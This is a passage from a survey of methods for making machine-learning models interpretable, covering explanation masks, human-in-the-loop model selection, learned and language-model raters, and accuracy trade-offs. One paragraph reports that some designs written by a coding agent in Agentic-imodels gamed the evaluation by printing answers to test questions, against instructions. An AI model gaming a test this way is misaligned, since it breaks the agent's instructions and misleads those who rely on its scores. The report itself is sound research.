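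Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But a mask that covered only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images, possibly because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

These results are close to a best case for the method, because Ross and colleagues planted the shortcuts and so knew exactly which features to mark. They also acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual features mean little to a person, as with the numbers that represent a word inside a language model.

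### When nobody can supply a mask

If nobody knows which features are misleading, the same loss can produce several different models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues call this procedure "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. For each example, mark every feature whose slope is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with this mask, which pushes it to rely on other features.
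4. Add the new network's most important features to the mask and repeat.

The search stops when accuracy falls or when the explanations no longer change. On the tiny coloured images, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected when no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although no one had marked the squares as inputs to ignore. On the combined flower and tumour data, the later networks did worse on the training data but better on the test data.

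The method samples from the models of similar accuracy, which later researchers call a Rashomon set. It doesn't identify which of them is right. On Decoy MNIST, the last network in the series used the squares again in some cases. On posts from two newsgroups, training accuracy stayed mostly high while test accuracy was unstable. An expert still has to look at the explanations and choose. Examples on which the networks disagree are good candidates for an expert to label or review first.

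### Penalising something other than the slope

A network can rely on a feature even when the slope is small, so several later methods keep the mask but replace the slope with another measure of how much the network relies on the marked features.

Ghitu and colleagues keep the slope but measure it at its worst nearby value. Their penalty for one example is

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖A ⊙ ∇f(x + A ⊙ ξ)‖

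where ξ is a change to the input, ε is its maximum size, and A ⊙ means that only the marked features count. In the earlier example of tanh(50x), a search from x = 1 with ε = 1.5 reaches x = 0, where the slope is 50. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for complex networks. The team therefore tries random changes, searches by gradient ascent or calculates an upper bound. They report an average accuracy about 6 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. They also argue that the original penalty works well only with a strong penalty on all the weights, which makes it harder for the network to learn from the relevant features too.

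Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, use influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if its training data changed. The full formula requires inverting a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. They omit this step and keep only the part that measures how changing each input feature would alter the training update to the weights. They multiply this by the input gradient and penalise the square of the product wherever the mask is 1. A marked feature is therefore heavily penalised if it affects both the prediction and what the network learns from the example. On Decoy MNIST, their network needed fewer passes through the data than one trained with the original penalty, but the full run took nine minutes instead of seven.

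Shao and colleagues also tested real photographs. In a set of images of horses and dogs, the network often looked at a source tag near the edge of the picture instead of the animal. In photographs of plant leaves, it looked at the background instead of the diseased spots. To test whether the network relied on the marked pixels, they scrambled either those pixels or all the others, then measured accuracy again. A network that ignores the marked pixels should do well when those are scrambled and badly when the others are.

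| Test images | No mask | Penalty on slopes | Penalty with influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, marked pixels scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, other pixels scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, marked pixels scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, other pixels scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the leaves, influence functions worked as intended. On the horses and dogs, Shao and colleagues count the result as a success because 84% is higher than 76%. But the network still classified 76% of the images correctly when everything except the marked area was scrambled, slightly more than before the correction. The simpler penalty on slopes reduced this figure to 65%, so it seems to have done more to stop the network from using the tag.

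Contextual decomposition splits the values in each layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part that comes from the rest. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues turned it into a penalty that lets training reduce the contribution of a whole marked region rather than of each pixel separately. In *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025), this penalty gave 97.2% accuracy on Decoy MNIST, compared with 99.0% for the original slope penalty and 52.8% for no penalty.

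The least computationally demanding alternative is to penalise activations. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image and produces a map with the same layout, so a tag in the top left corner of an X-ray affects the top left corner of the map. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, shrink the mask to the size of each map and penalise the absolute activations under it. Pushing a ReLU unit to zero also removes its slope, so the input gradients of the marked pixels fall as well. The network has already calculated the activations to make its prediction, so training doesn't need second derivatives. The table gives the training steps per second for three common image networks, with memory in gigabytes in brackets.

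| Network | No penalty | Slopes | Influence functions | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.1 (4.4) | 2.6 (9.7) | 1.7 (8.6) | 11.8 (4.4) |
| ResNet-18 | 38.5 (2.5) | 12.5 (3.2) | 7.3 (4.0) | 36.7 (2.5) |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 (4.4) | 3.0 (9.2) | out of memory | 12.0 (4.5) |

The activation penalty was also more reliable in these deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues added one short text tag to children's chest X-rays showing pneumonia and another to those showing healthy lungs, then swapped the tags in the test. With the activation penalty, the swap hardly affected any of the three networks. The slope penalty failed on DenseNet-121 and influence functions failed on VGG-16, though both had looked successful while the tags matched the diagnosis. On knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, networks trained with either of these two methods remained sensitive to the tags, while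 those trained with the activation penalty performed similarly to a network trained on clean images. One explanation is that a tag can have a small slope at the input and still reappear in deeper layers.

To choose the penalty strength for all three methods, Zhang and colleagues used held-out images in which the tags no longer matched the diagnosis. A hospital with only contaminated images couldn't do this and would have to use a rule of thumb like that of Ross and colleagues.

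### Explain, correct and retrain

All these methods assume that someone already knows the shortcut. In practice, people often discover it by looking at the network's explanations. Teso and Kersting made this into a procedure in 2019 under the name explanatory interactive learning:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Select a few examples, such as those the model is least certain about.
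3. Show a person the model's prediction for each one, with an explanation such as a heat map of the important pixels.
4. The person corrects the prediction if it is wrong, and marks any part of the explanation that should not matter.
5. Resume training with the corrections, and repeat.

The second step saves the person from annotating the whole dataset. But a network that has learned a shortcut is often very confident, so selecting only uncertain examples may miss the shortcut. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) therefore also selects examples the network is confident about.

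The last step can use the marks in a penalty, as above, or to make counterexamples, as a method called CAIPI does. Counterexamples are copies of the image with the marked area changed and the label left the same. For Decoy MNIST, these could be copies of a 7 with squares of many different shades, so that the square no longer predicts the digit. This works with any kind of classifier, because it doesn't require gradients. But it makes the training set larger, and someone has to decide how to change the marked features realistically. That is easy for a grey square, but harder for a blood test that depends on other measurements. Ross and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring a penalty.

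These studies provide little evidence of how the loop works with real people. The study of gender classification takes its corrections from existing outlines of the people in the photographs, instead of asking anyone to look at the explanations. Shao and colleagues describe their experiments as simulated and list putting people into the training loop as a next step. People get tired, miss faint tags and disagree with each other, and perfect masks supplied by a program don't reflect this. Simulations like these also can't show whether a person would notice the shortcut in a heat map. Shao and colleagues also point out that their method can't express some corrections that don't fit in a mask, such as "colour is not relevant".

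### Wrong and incomplete masks

Missing masks seem to do less harm than inaccurate ones. Ghitu and colleagues report that their method works with masks for only 20% of the training examples, and that the quality of the masks matters more than their number. For a dataset the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, 20% is still 12,000 masks.

Zhang and colleagues tested inaccurate masks generated by another network. They trained a teacher network on clean images, equal to 10% or 1% of the training data, and marked the pixels that had little effect on its predictions. A teacher that has never seen the tags should treat them as unimportant. The resulting masks include a lot of ordinary background and miss some of the tags. On the chest X-rays, the students still hardly relied on the tags, and they beat both teachers, whose F-scores were 0.869 and 0.668. Masks from the teacher trained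 on fewer images were almost as good as masks from the other. With random masks, two of the three networks relied on the tags again, so the benefit doesn't come from penalising activations in general.

The same approach mostly failed on the knee X-rays. DenseNet-121 kept good accuracy but remained somewhat sensitive to the tags. VGG-16 relied on them, and ResNet-18 did not train well. Marking a larger area to be sure of covering the tags made some networks more sensitive to them. The penalty then probably falls partly on the knee joint, which pushes the network to rely more on the tags.

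### Masks from vision-language models

Recent work tries to avoid manual annotation by using vision-language models, which connect images with text and can find an object from its description. Yang and colleagues use one to map the location of the "digit" in each image, then penalise the difference between that map and the classifier's map of important areas. For the first 11 to 13 passes through the data, they train the classifier only to reduce this difference, and after that they also train it to classify.

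On Decoy MNIST, this gave 96.2% accuracy, slightly below the 99.0% for exact masks with the slope penalty. The method saves people from drawing thousands of masks, but they must still discover what the network does wrong. Here, they had to know about the shortcut to include "corner patch" in the text descriptions of the background.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on digits with a different colour for each number, then reversed the colours in the test. An ordinary network and one with the slope penalty were each right 0.1% of the time. A mask can't separate colour from shape when both are in the same pixels. Contextual decomposition reached 31.0%, and the new method reached 64.9%. But for this test the team first reduced the maps to a thin band around the edge of each digit, which builds in the knowledge that shape matters and colour doesn't.

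*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applies the idea to large vision transformers already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. A language model lists the visible parts and surroundings that help identify each kind, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The loss rewards the network for relying on these areas and penalises it for relying on anything else. Another term keeps the network's predictions stable. Without it, the explanations improve but accuracy falls sharply. The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 kinds of object.

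The main tests used photographs that often mislead such networks. On ImageNet-A, a collection chosen for this reason, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across four networks for the kinds of object in the fine-tuning set, and by 8.0 points for other kinds. The networks therefore seem to have learned to rely less on backgrounds in general, not just on those in the 1,500 images.

The advantage of listing the parts is less certain. For one network, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 16.1% before fine-tuning, 24.1% with outlines of the whole object and 26.1% with the parts. But in another comparison in the same paper, the version with the parts scored 24.1%. The difference between the two kinds of mask is therefore no larger than the difference between the two results for the version with the parts.

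The experiments also give some support to Ross and colleagues' decision to shrink irrelevant slopes instead of enlarging relevant ones. When Elisha and colleagues removed the penalty on irrelevant areas, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for relevant areas made no difference on ImageNet-A. But on drawings and other artistic images, where backgrounds are often plain, the reward mattered more than the penalty.

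*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that masks generated automatically by ready-made segmentation models can be imprecise and can reduce a classifier's accuracy. It proposes training a second network to draw the masks, alternating between that network and the classifier so that each improves the other. These masks suit the task better because they depend on what helps with it, but they no longer represent an independent human judgement. If a shortcut helps with the training data, the mask may include it.

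### Better explanations without better behaviour

A penalty on explanations is useful only if changing the explanation also changes what the network relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, test this with small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They add one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background matched to each kind of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. In the test images, the shortcut is random. The correct mask is the outline of the garment.

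They compare two ways of using the same masks. One penalises the explanation for giving importance to the background or for failing to match the outline. The other changes the training images, mainly by adding copies that show only the garment. Changing the images increased accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and penalising the explanation increased it by at most 1.6. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the penalty strength that did best on images with random shortcuts.

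The order was reversed for the explanations. Penalising the explanations increased the share of importance inside the garment by up to 14 points on average, while training on copies without a background had a smaller effect. The improvement was clearest for explanations that use gradients, which the penalty targets, and weaker for methods that cover parts of the image and observe how the prediction changes. If the network had stopped using the background, both kinds of explanation should have improved.

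Dembinsky and colleagues also measured behaviour directly by showing the networks only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on copies without a background made the networks rely more on the garment when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It helped less with the colour tint, which also covers the garment. The penalties on explanations had smaller and less consistent effects for all three shortcuts. No method made a notable difference on images without a shortcut. On images where the shortcut still worked, the corrected networks were often less accurate than before.

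In one case, the team combined all the methods on images of garments in which a square indicated the correct label 95% of the time. The network became more accurate on images with random squares and relied more on the garment, and its explanations highlighted the garment. But when the researchers replaced the pixels that the explanations ranked highest, the predictions changed less than they had for the uncorrected network. The explanations had shifted more towards the garment than the network's behaviour had. Before the correction, the heat map had accurately shown that the network was relying on the square, which it should have ignored.

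## Using people's response times to choose a model

With the human-in-the-loop interpretability prior, Lage and colleagues directly measure whether people can follow a finished model. They time people as they work out what a model would predict, and favour the models whose predictions people work out fastest. Masks bring an expert's knowledge into training but don't measure whether people can follow the result, and path lengths and rule counts are only proxies for it.

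The method handles accuracy and interpretability separately. It first trains hundreds of varied models and discards those below an accuracy threshold. People then test a few of the remaining models, one at a time, and an algorithm uses their response times to choose the next model to test.

### Turning time into a prior

As in the Bayesian methods above, the aim is to find the MAP model. Here the likelihood is the same for every model above the accuracy threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a tree with an accuracy of 83% has no advantage over one with 81%. The choice between them depends only on the prior, which Lage and colleagues calculate from a score for each model M and input x:

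score(x, M) = max(T − t(x, M), 0)

Here t(x, M) is the average time people take to work out model M's prediction for x, and T is a cap that limits the effect of extremely slow answers. The prior probability of M is proportional to its average score over the inputs. The researchers estimate this average from a small sample.

If the cap is 60 seconds, a model with a mean response time of 20 seconds scores 40 and one with a mean of 35 seconds scores 25, so the prior makes the first 1.6 times as probable. The score doesn't measure whether people's answers are right, so a model that people often misread could still score well if they answered quickly. In the experiments with people, more than 85% of answers were right, which limits this problem.

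For a neural network, people would see a small decision tree that imitates the network near one input. To build the tree, the algorithm makes 10,000 altered copies of the input and records the network's prediction for each. It then looks for the simplest tree that matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of the copies held back for checking. If nearly all the copies get the same prediction, there is nothing for a tree to explain, and the input gets the full score T.

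This rule can favour a network whose explanations are harder to follow. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds, and 20% of one network's inputs need a tree that takes 30 seconds to follow. The network's score is 0.2 × (60 − 30) + 0.8 × 60 = 54. If 40% of another network's inputs need a tree, but each takes 20 seconds, its score is 0.4 × (60 − 20) + 0.6 × 60 = 52. The first network scores higher because fewer of its inputs need an explanation.

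### Choosing the next model to test

People have time to test only about ten of the hundreds of models, so the algorithm has to estimate the response times for the others. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from similar cases and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Two models count as similar if they rely on the same features to about the same degree. The prediction is more certain for a model similar to ones that people have already tested.

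The algorithm then tests the model with the smallest lower confidence bound:

bound = predicted time − κ · uncertainty

Lage and colleagues set κ to 1. Suppose the predicted times for two models are 30 ± 2 and 33 ± 8 seconds. Their lower bounds are 28 and 25 seconds, so the algorithm tests the second model next, although its predicted time is longer. People might respond much faster than predicted with that model, but they are unlikely to take much less than 28 seconds with the first. With κ at zero, the algorithm would always choose the shortest predicted time and might never try an unfamiliar kind of model. After each test, it updates all its predictions.

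### Simulated tests of four proxies

The experiments used four datasets. For mushrooms (edible or poisonous), census incomes and a synthetic problem, Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees per dataset, with accuracy thresholds of 95%, 80% and 90% respectively. For the forest cover dataset, they trained 250 neural networks to classify cover types, with a threshold of 75%, above the 71% that logistic regression could reach.

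The simulations that preceded the experiments with people used a computable proxy in place of response time. The four proxies were the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the total number of nodes and the number of features the model uses. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another, so a designer who minimises the wrong proxy may miss the model that people would find easiest.

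The simulations also compared an exact calculation of the wrong proxy with a rough estimate of the right one, based on a few inputs. The rough estimate could identify a better model, although the forest-cover networks needed more inputs than the trees. This is the main argument for asking people, who can answer only a few questions about each model. But human response times also vary between people and between attempts, while the simulated estimates varied only with the choice of inputs, so people would probably have to answer more questions than the simulations suggest.

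In 100 simulated runs for each proxy, ten rounds of the search found better models than ten random picks.

### Tests with people

The human runs used decision trees for the mushroom and census data. Nine machine-learning researchers took part in the mushroom run and seven in the census run. In each of ten rounds, they answered eight questions about one tree, and the algorithm then chose the next tree based on their average response time.

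Over the rounds, response times fell to about the same level as for the trees that scored best on computable proxies. The search ended with trees that had few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and with trees that used few features on the census data. The algorithm had no access to these proxies, so the trees' low scores on them came from selecting on response times alone. Minimising the right proxy would have worked about as well on these datasets, but with response times the designer doesn't have to know in advance which proxy is right.

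Some of the improvement could have come from practice. As a check, one person took the same quiz ten times and was only about two seconds faster by the end, which is less than the improvement in the main runs. But the differences between models were not statistically significant, and each dataset had only one run, so the result is weak evidence that people need different kinds of simplicity for different tasks.

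A pilot study with crowdworkers was too noisy to use. Thirty-three people worked with a tree of medium path length and 24 with one of long path length. The longer tree looked slightly easier by mean response time (30.9 seconds against 31.6) but harder by median (30.3 seconds against 26.9). Each crowdworker saw only one tree, so differences between people were mixed with differences between trees. The researchers who took part in the main runs saw every tree, which reduced this problem. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run with that many crowdworkers would cost about $1,000.

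The evidence doesn't cover neural networks, because all the tests of networks were simulated. Machine-learning researchers are also more used to decision trees than most doctors or loan officers are. And the study reports no accuracy on held-out data, so it doesn't show how well the selected trees predict new cases.

The method can only choose from existing models, because the feedback isn't used to compute the gradient. If all 500 trees are hard to follow, it picks the least difficult one. The collection therefore needs to be varied, so Lage and colleagues chose settings such as tree depth at random.

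Response time also depends on the question people answer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) timed people as they used written rules. Each extra line added about one second, while each newly defined concept added about six. Questions about how a change to the input would affect the answer took 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions. A model that people can simulate quickly may therefore not be the best for a doctor who wants to know what would lower a patient's risk.

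### Human feedback on concepts

People can also influence a model while it is being built. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, ask the user to approve the definition of every concept in a concept bottleneck model. Each concept is a list of features and counts as present if a patient's record contains at least one of them. "Anxiety", for example, might include a diagnosis of generalised anxiety and a prescription for lorazepam. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts.

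The user starts each concept with one feature. The algorithm then extends the list:

1. It calculates how accurate the model would be with each unused feature added to the concept, and keeps the best 5% of all features.
2. From these, it proposes the feature that the user seems most likely to accept. It estimates this from how often the feature occurs in the same records as those the user has already accepted or rejected.
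3. If the user accepts, the feature joins the concept and the algorithm refits the logistic regression. If not, the concept stays as it was.

Both criteria are necessary. Adding an insomnia diagnosis to the "anxiety" concept might improve predictions, but the concept would no longer mean what its name suggests. If the algorithm chose features only because the user was likely to accept them, the concepts would be sensible but might not help with the prediction.

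Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a restaurant's rating was good or bad from the words in its reviews. The second was to predict from medical records whether patients with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The table shows accuracy on new cases after ten proposals per concept. Concept accuracy measures how well the learned concepts match definitions the researchers wrote by hand.

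| Method | Restaurants: prediction | Restaurants: concepts | Depression: prediction | Depression: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves features | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| User labels whole cases | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Topic model guided by the user | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Sparse logistic regression on raw features | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

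Approving features gave the most accurate concepts in both tasks. An earlier user study cited by Lage and Doshi-Velez found that people can label a feature in a fraction of the time they need to label a whole case. To label a case for anxiety, for example, a doctor would have to read the patient's entire record.

The feedback in these tests came from a program that accepted every feature in the hand-written definition. A real user could accept a feature that sounds right but makes the concept worse, and Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how often this would happen. The experiments show that reliable answers would be useful, but they do not show whether people can give them.

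### Learning to predict people's ratings

Another way to reduce the number of user studies is to train a second model to predict people's judgements, then consult it as often as necessary during training. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) applies this to mathematical formulas. According to *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 334 people took the earlier paper's survey, in which they calculated the results of formulas and judged how the results would vary. The 2020 paper fitted a linear model to their answers, then used it as an objective in genetic programming, a search method that repeatedly alters and recombines formulas. This produced significantly better results than minimising formula length.

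Virgolin and colleagues train a separate rating model for each user during the search. The user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network gives the formulas ratings r₁ and r₂. If the user prefers the first, training minimises r₂ − r₁, which raises the first formula's rating relative to the second's. The system shows the user the formulas whose ratings are least certain. The search's two objectives are the latest ratings and prediction error, so each click can change which formulas it keeps.

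Sixty-one engineering students tried the system on house prices and credit decisions, in runs of about ten minutes. They then compared formulas from their own run with similarly accurate ones from searches that used either formula length or the 2020 model. Among the more complex formulas, they mostly preferred their own, by about 10 to 20%, except on the credit data, where they favoured those from the length-based search by about 7%. For simpler formulas, the measure used in the search made little difference.

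Using personal ratings sometimes made predictions worse. For house prices, formulas midway between the most accurate and the most interpretable had a mean squared error of 28.9 when the search used personal ratings, and 24.2 when it minimised length. On average, the students' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled formula length, so a single rating model for everyone might do nearly as well as a personal one. The students didn't know what the variables stood for, and the rating network received only six properties of each formula, such as its length and number of operations. The network therefore learned to combine existing proxies, but could not learn whether a formula made sense for house prices.

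Learned ratings can also help to train image networks. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) work with networks that classify a photograph by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are patches from training images. A prototype for a kind of bird should show a feature such as its head or wing, but some show only the background.

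Crowdworkers rated how well the highlighted area in each image matched the bird, on a scale from 1 to 5. From 500 ratings, Li and colleagues formed 49,000 pairs and trained a reward model to predict which member of each pair people had rated higher. The model was right on 90.1% of new pairs. The algorithm then moves poorly rated prototypes towards image patches with high rewards, using the rewards as weights in the objective, so human ratings affect the gradient through the reward model. It replaces prototypes that are still poor with randomly chosen patches that meet a minimum reward. Finally, it retrains the whole network with the original loss.

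Changing only the prototypes cut one network's accuracy from 77.6% to 50.4%, because its other layers were still fitted to the old ones. Retraining raised it to 79.6%. Five of the six networks ended up more accurate than they began. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but this is weak evidence of better explanations because the same reward model had guided the changes. The overlap between the highlighted area and the bird, measured separately, rose from 73% to 87%. But crowdworkers were told to base their ratings mainly on overlap, so this measure is close to what training optimized. Neither measure shows whether people became better at predicting the network's answers.

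### Language models as raters

Language models can answer thousands of questions about a model, so recent methods use them in place of people. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) designs new kinds of prediction model for tables of data. A second language model reads a printed description of each fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it predicts for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers. The agent uses this score and the prediction error to revise its program, then tries again.

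One design, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests that the agent had not seen during development. It predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, a neural network for tables, but TabPFN passed only 17% of those tests. However, some designs scored well during development by printing answers to the test questions in their descriptions, which the agent's instructions prohibited, and their scores fell on new tests.

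Several designs also display a simpler model than the one they use to make predictions. HingeEBM, for example, shows one slope for each feature but predicts with a more precise, bent curve. This raises the fidelity problem again, because the displayed model may not match the predictions. Singh and colleagues designed the score for software agents and say it is unclear how well it measures what people can understand.

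*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rating to train a language model directly. The model describes how it behaves and separately produces the behaviour. A program or another language model scores how well the description predicts the behaviour. Reinforcement learning uses that score as a reward to make high-scoring descriptions more likely, so the rating enters the gradient here too.

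In one test, the model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads. The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated probability. If it produced seven heads in ten flips, the reward would be −6.1 for stating 0.7 and −6.9 for stating 0.5. Training on 40 of the coins improved the model's descriptions of ten others. The R² between its stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

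In another test, the model wrote rules for which requests it would refuse. After training, a separate language model could use these rules to predict the first model's refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%. Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training the model's responses to fit its rules. On a standard set of harmful requests, the failure rate fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. This training makes the model more predictable but doesn't make its internal calculations easier to follow.

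All these methods depend on the rater using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models as raters and asked them to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half the test cases, so a rater who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the raters scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names, and adding explanations made little difference. They seem to have mostly solved the task themselves, sometimes making the same mistakes as the classifier.

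Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a useless explanation that only revealed what each label meant, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". It scored higher than every real concept-based explanation. Using such a score as the training reward would favour explanations that reveal what the labels mean over those that describe how the classifier works.

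## What the constraints cost in predictive power

Penalties, priors, masks and human ratings all narrow the choice of models. If training always found the best model available, a narrower choice could never lower the training loss. But it can lower the error on new cases, because a flexible model also learns patterns that occur only by chance in the training data. A constraint may therefore improve predictions, worsen them or make no difference.

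### Approximation error and estimation error

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy divide a classifier's error rate on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error rate that any allowed model could reach. The estimation error is the rest, which arises because training chooses a model using a limited sample of cases.

A constraint can raise the approximation error but never lower it. The constraint often lowers the estimation error, because fewer of the allowed models fit the sample by chance. It also never increases the VC dimension V, which is the largest number of cases that the allowed models can label in every possible way. A standard bound on the estimation error grows with √(V/n), where n is the number of training cases.

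Suppose the best possible rule list is wrong for 12% of new patients and the best possible network for 10%. Suppose also that the estimation error is 0.4/√n for the list and 1.6/√n for the network.

| Training patients | Error of the rule list | Error of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% + 2% = 14% | 10% + 8% = 18% |
| 3,600 | 12% + 0.7% = 12.7% | 10% + 2.7% = 12.7% |
| 40,000 | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% | 10% + 0.8% = 10.8% |

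Choosing the list improves predictions by 4 percentage points with 400 patients but makes them 1.4 points worse with 40,000. This drop approaches 2 points as the data grow.

Earlier results fit this pattern. Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients improved a network's predictions on the sepsis data, probably because the network was overfitting without it. The gain in accuracy from Erion and colleagues' sparsity prior also depended on having little data.

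Dziugaite and colleagues describe an exception, which arises when the flexible set contains an almost perfect model. Its estimation error can then fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the network may start to outperform the list with far fewer cases. Their analysis also assumes that which models count as interpretable doesn't depend on the training cases, so it doesn't strictly cover tree regularisation, which measures path length on those cases.

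### The argument that there is usually no loss

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. She argues that after careful preprocessing of such data, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or decision lists.

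One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data. One of them won a prize. It was an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up.

Rudin also points out that the three-rule CORELS list predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that the list matches the best model that machine learning could produce. She also cites other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

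A short model can also be more accurate in use than a long one with the same test score. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each item wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid supports a stronger claim, that interpretability can improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. By interpreting the results, her team could correct errors in the data and build better features, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Their best models were sparse. But a team could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data, so a fair comparison would retrain both kinds of model after each correction.

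*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the lost predictive power matters depends on the decision the model is used for.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can follow. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define the trade-off, which arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

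Whether there is a trade-off depends on the margin. In the example above, the best possible list is 2 points worse than the best possible network. With a margin of 1 point, no list is in the set, so there is a trade-off. Widening the margin to 2 points adds the best list to the set and removes the trade-off, although the models are the same.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, show that simpler models must exist in the Rashomon set under certain assumptions. One is that the set is large enough to contain several separate balls, each consisting of all the models within a fixed distance of a central one. Another is that every complex model has a simple model within that distance. Each ball then contains at least one simple model, which is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. The Rashomon set illustrated in *Leo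 Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) has room for four balls, so it contains at least four simple models.

Noise in the data makes a large set more likely. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. They find that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of how people train models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) sets out the steps:

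1. Random variation in the outcomes makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample.
2. Flexible models then overfit more easily.
3. Cross-validation reveals the overfitting, so the practitioner switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total, and models from an even simpler class are likely to be about as accurate.

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose a network gives the wrong label in 5% of cases and a rule list in 10%, but clerks recorded a random 20% of the labels wrongly. The network's measured error is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, and the list's is 26%. The gap falls from 5 points to 3, so a fixed margin includes models it would have excluded with clean labels. With 400 test cases, the standard error of the network's measured error also rises from about 1.1 to 2.1 points, which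 makes the gap harder to detect.

In this example, the list is still wrong about twice as many people, and the bad records hide only part of the difference. The argument is more convincing when the events themselves are uncertain. Two patients with the same records may have different outcomes, and no model can use a distinction that isn't in the data.

The argument also requires simple models to be nearly as accurate as complex ones, a condition that *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* states explicitly. An additive model may come close to a good neural network for credit scoring, but a short rule list cannot do so for photographs. Rudin acknowledges that a simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find. She suggests that similar performance on a dataset by very different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, is a rough sign that one exists.

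### Losses on images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, and that interpretability is harder to define there. She argues that networks can still be somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. Her example is prototype networks, the kind that Li and colleagues retrained with human ratings. These have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But the constraint is light, since the deep layers that determine whether part of a photograph resembles a prototype are as hard to follow as before.

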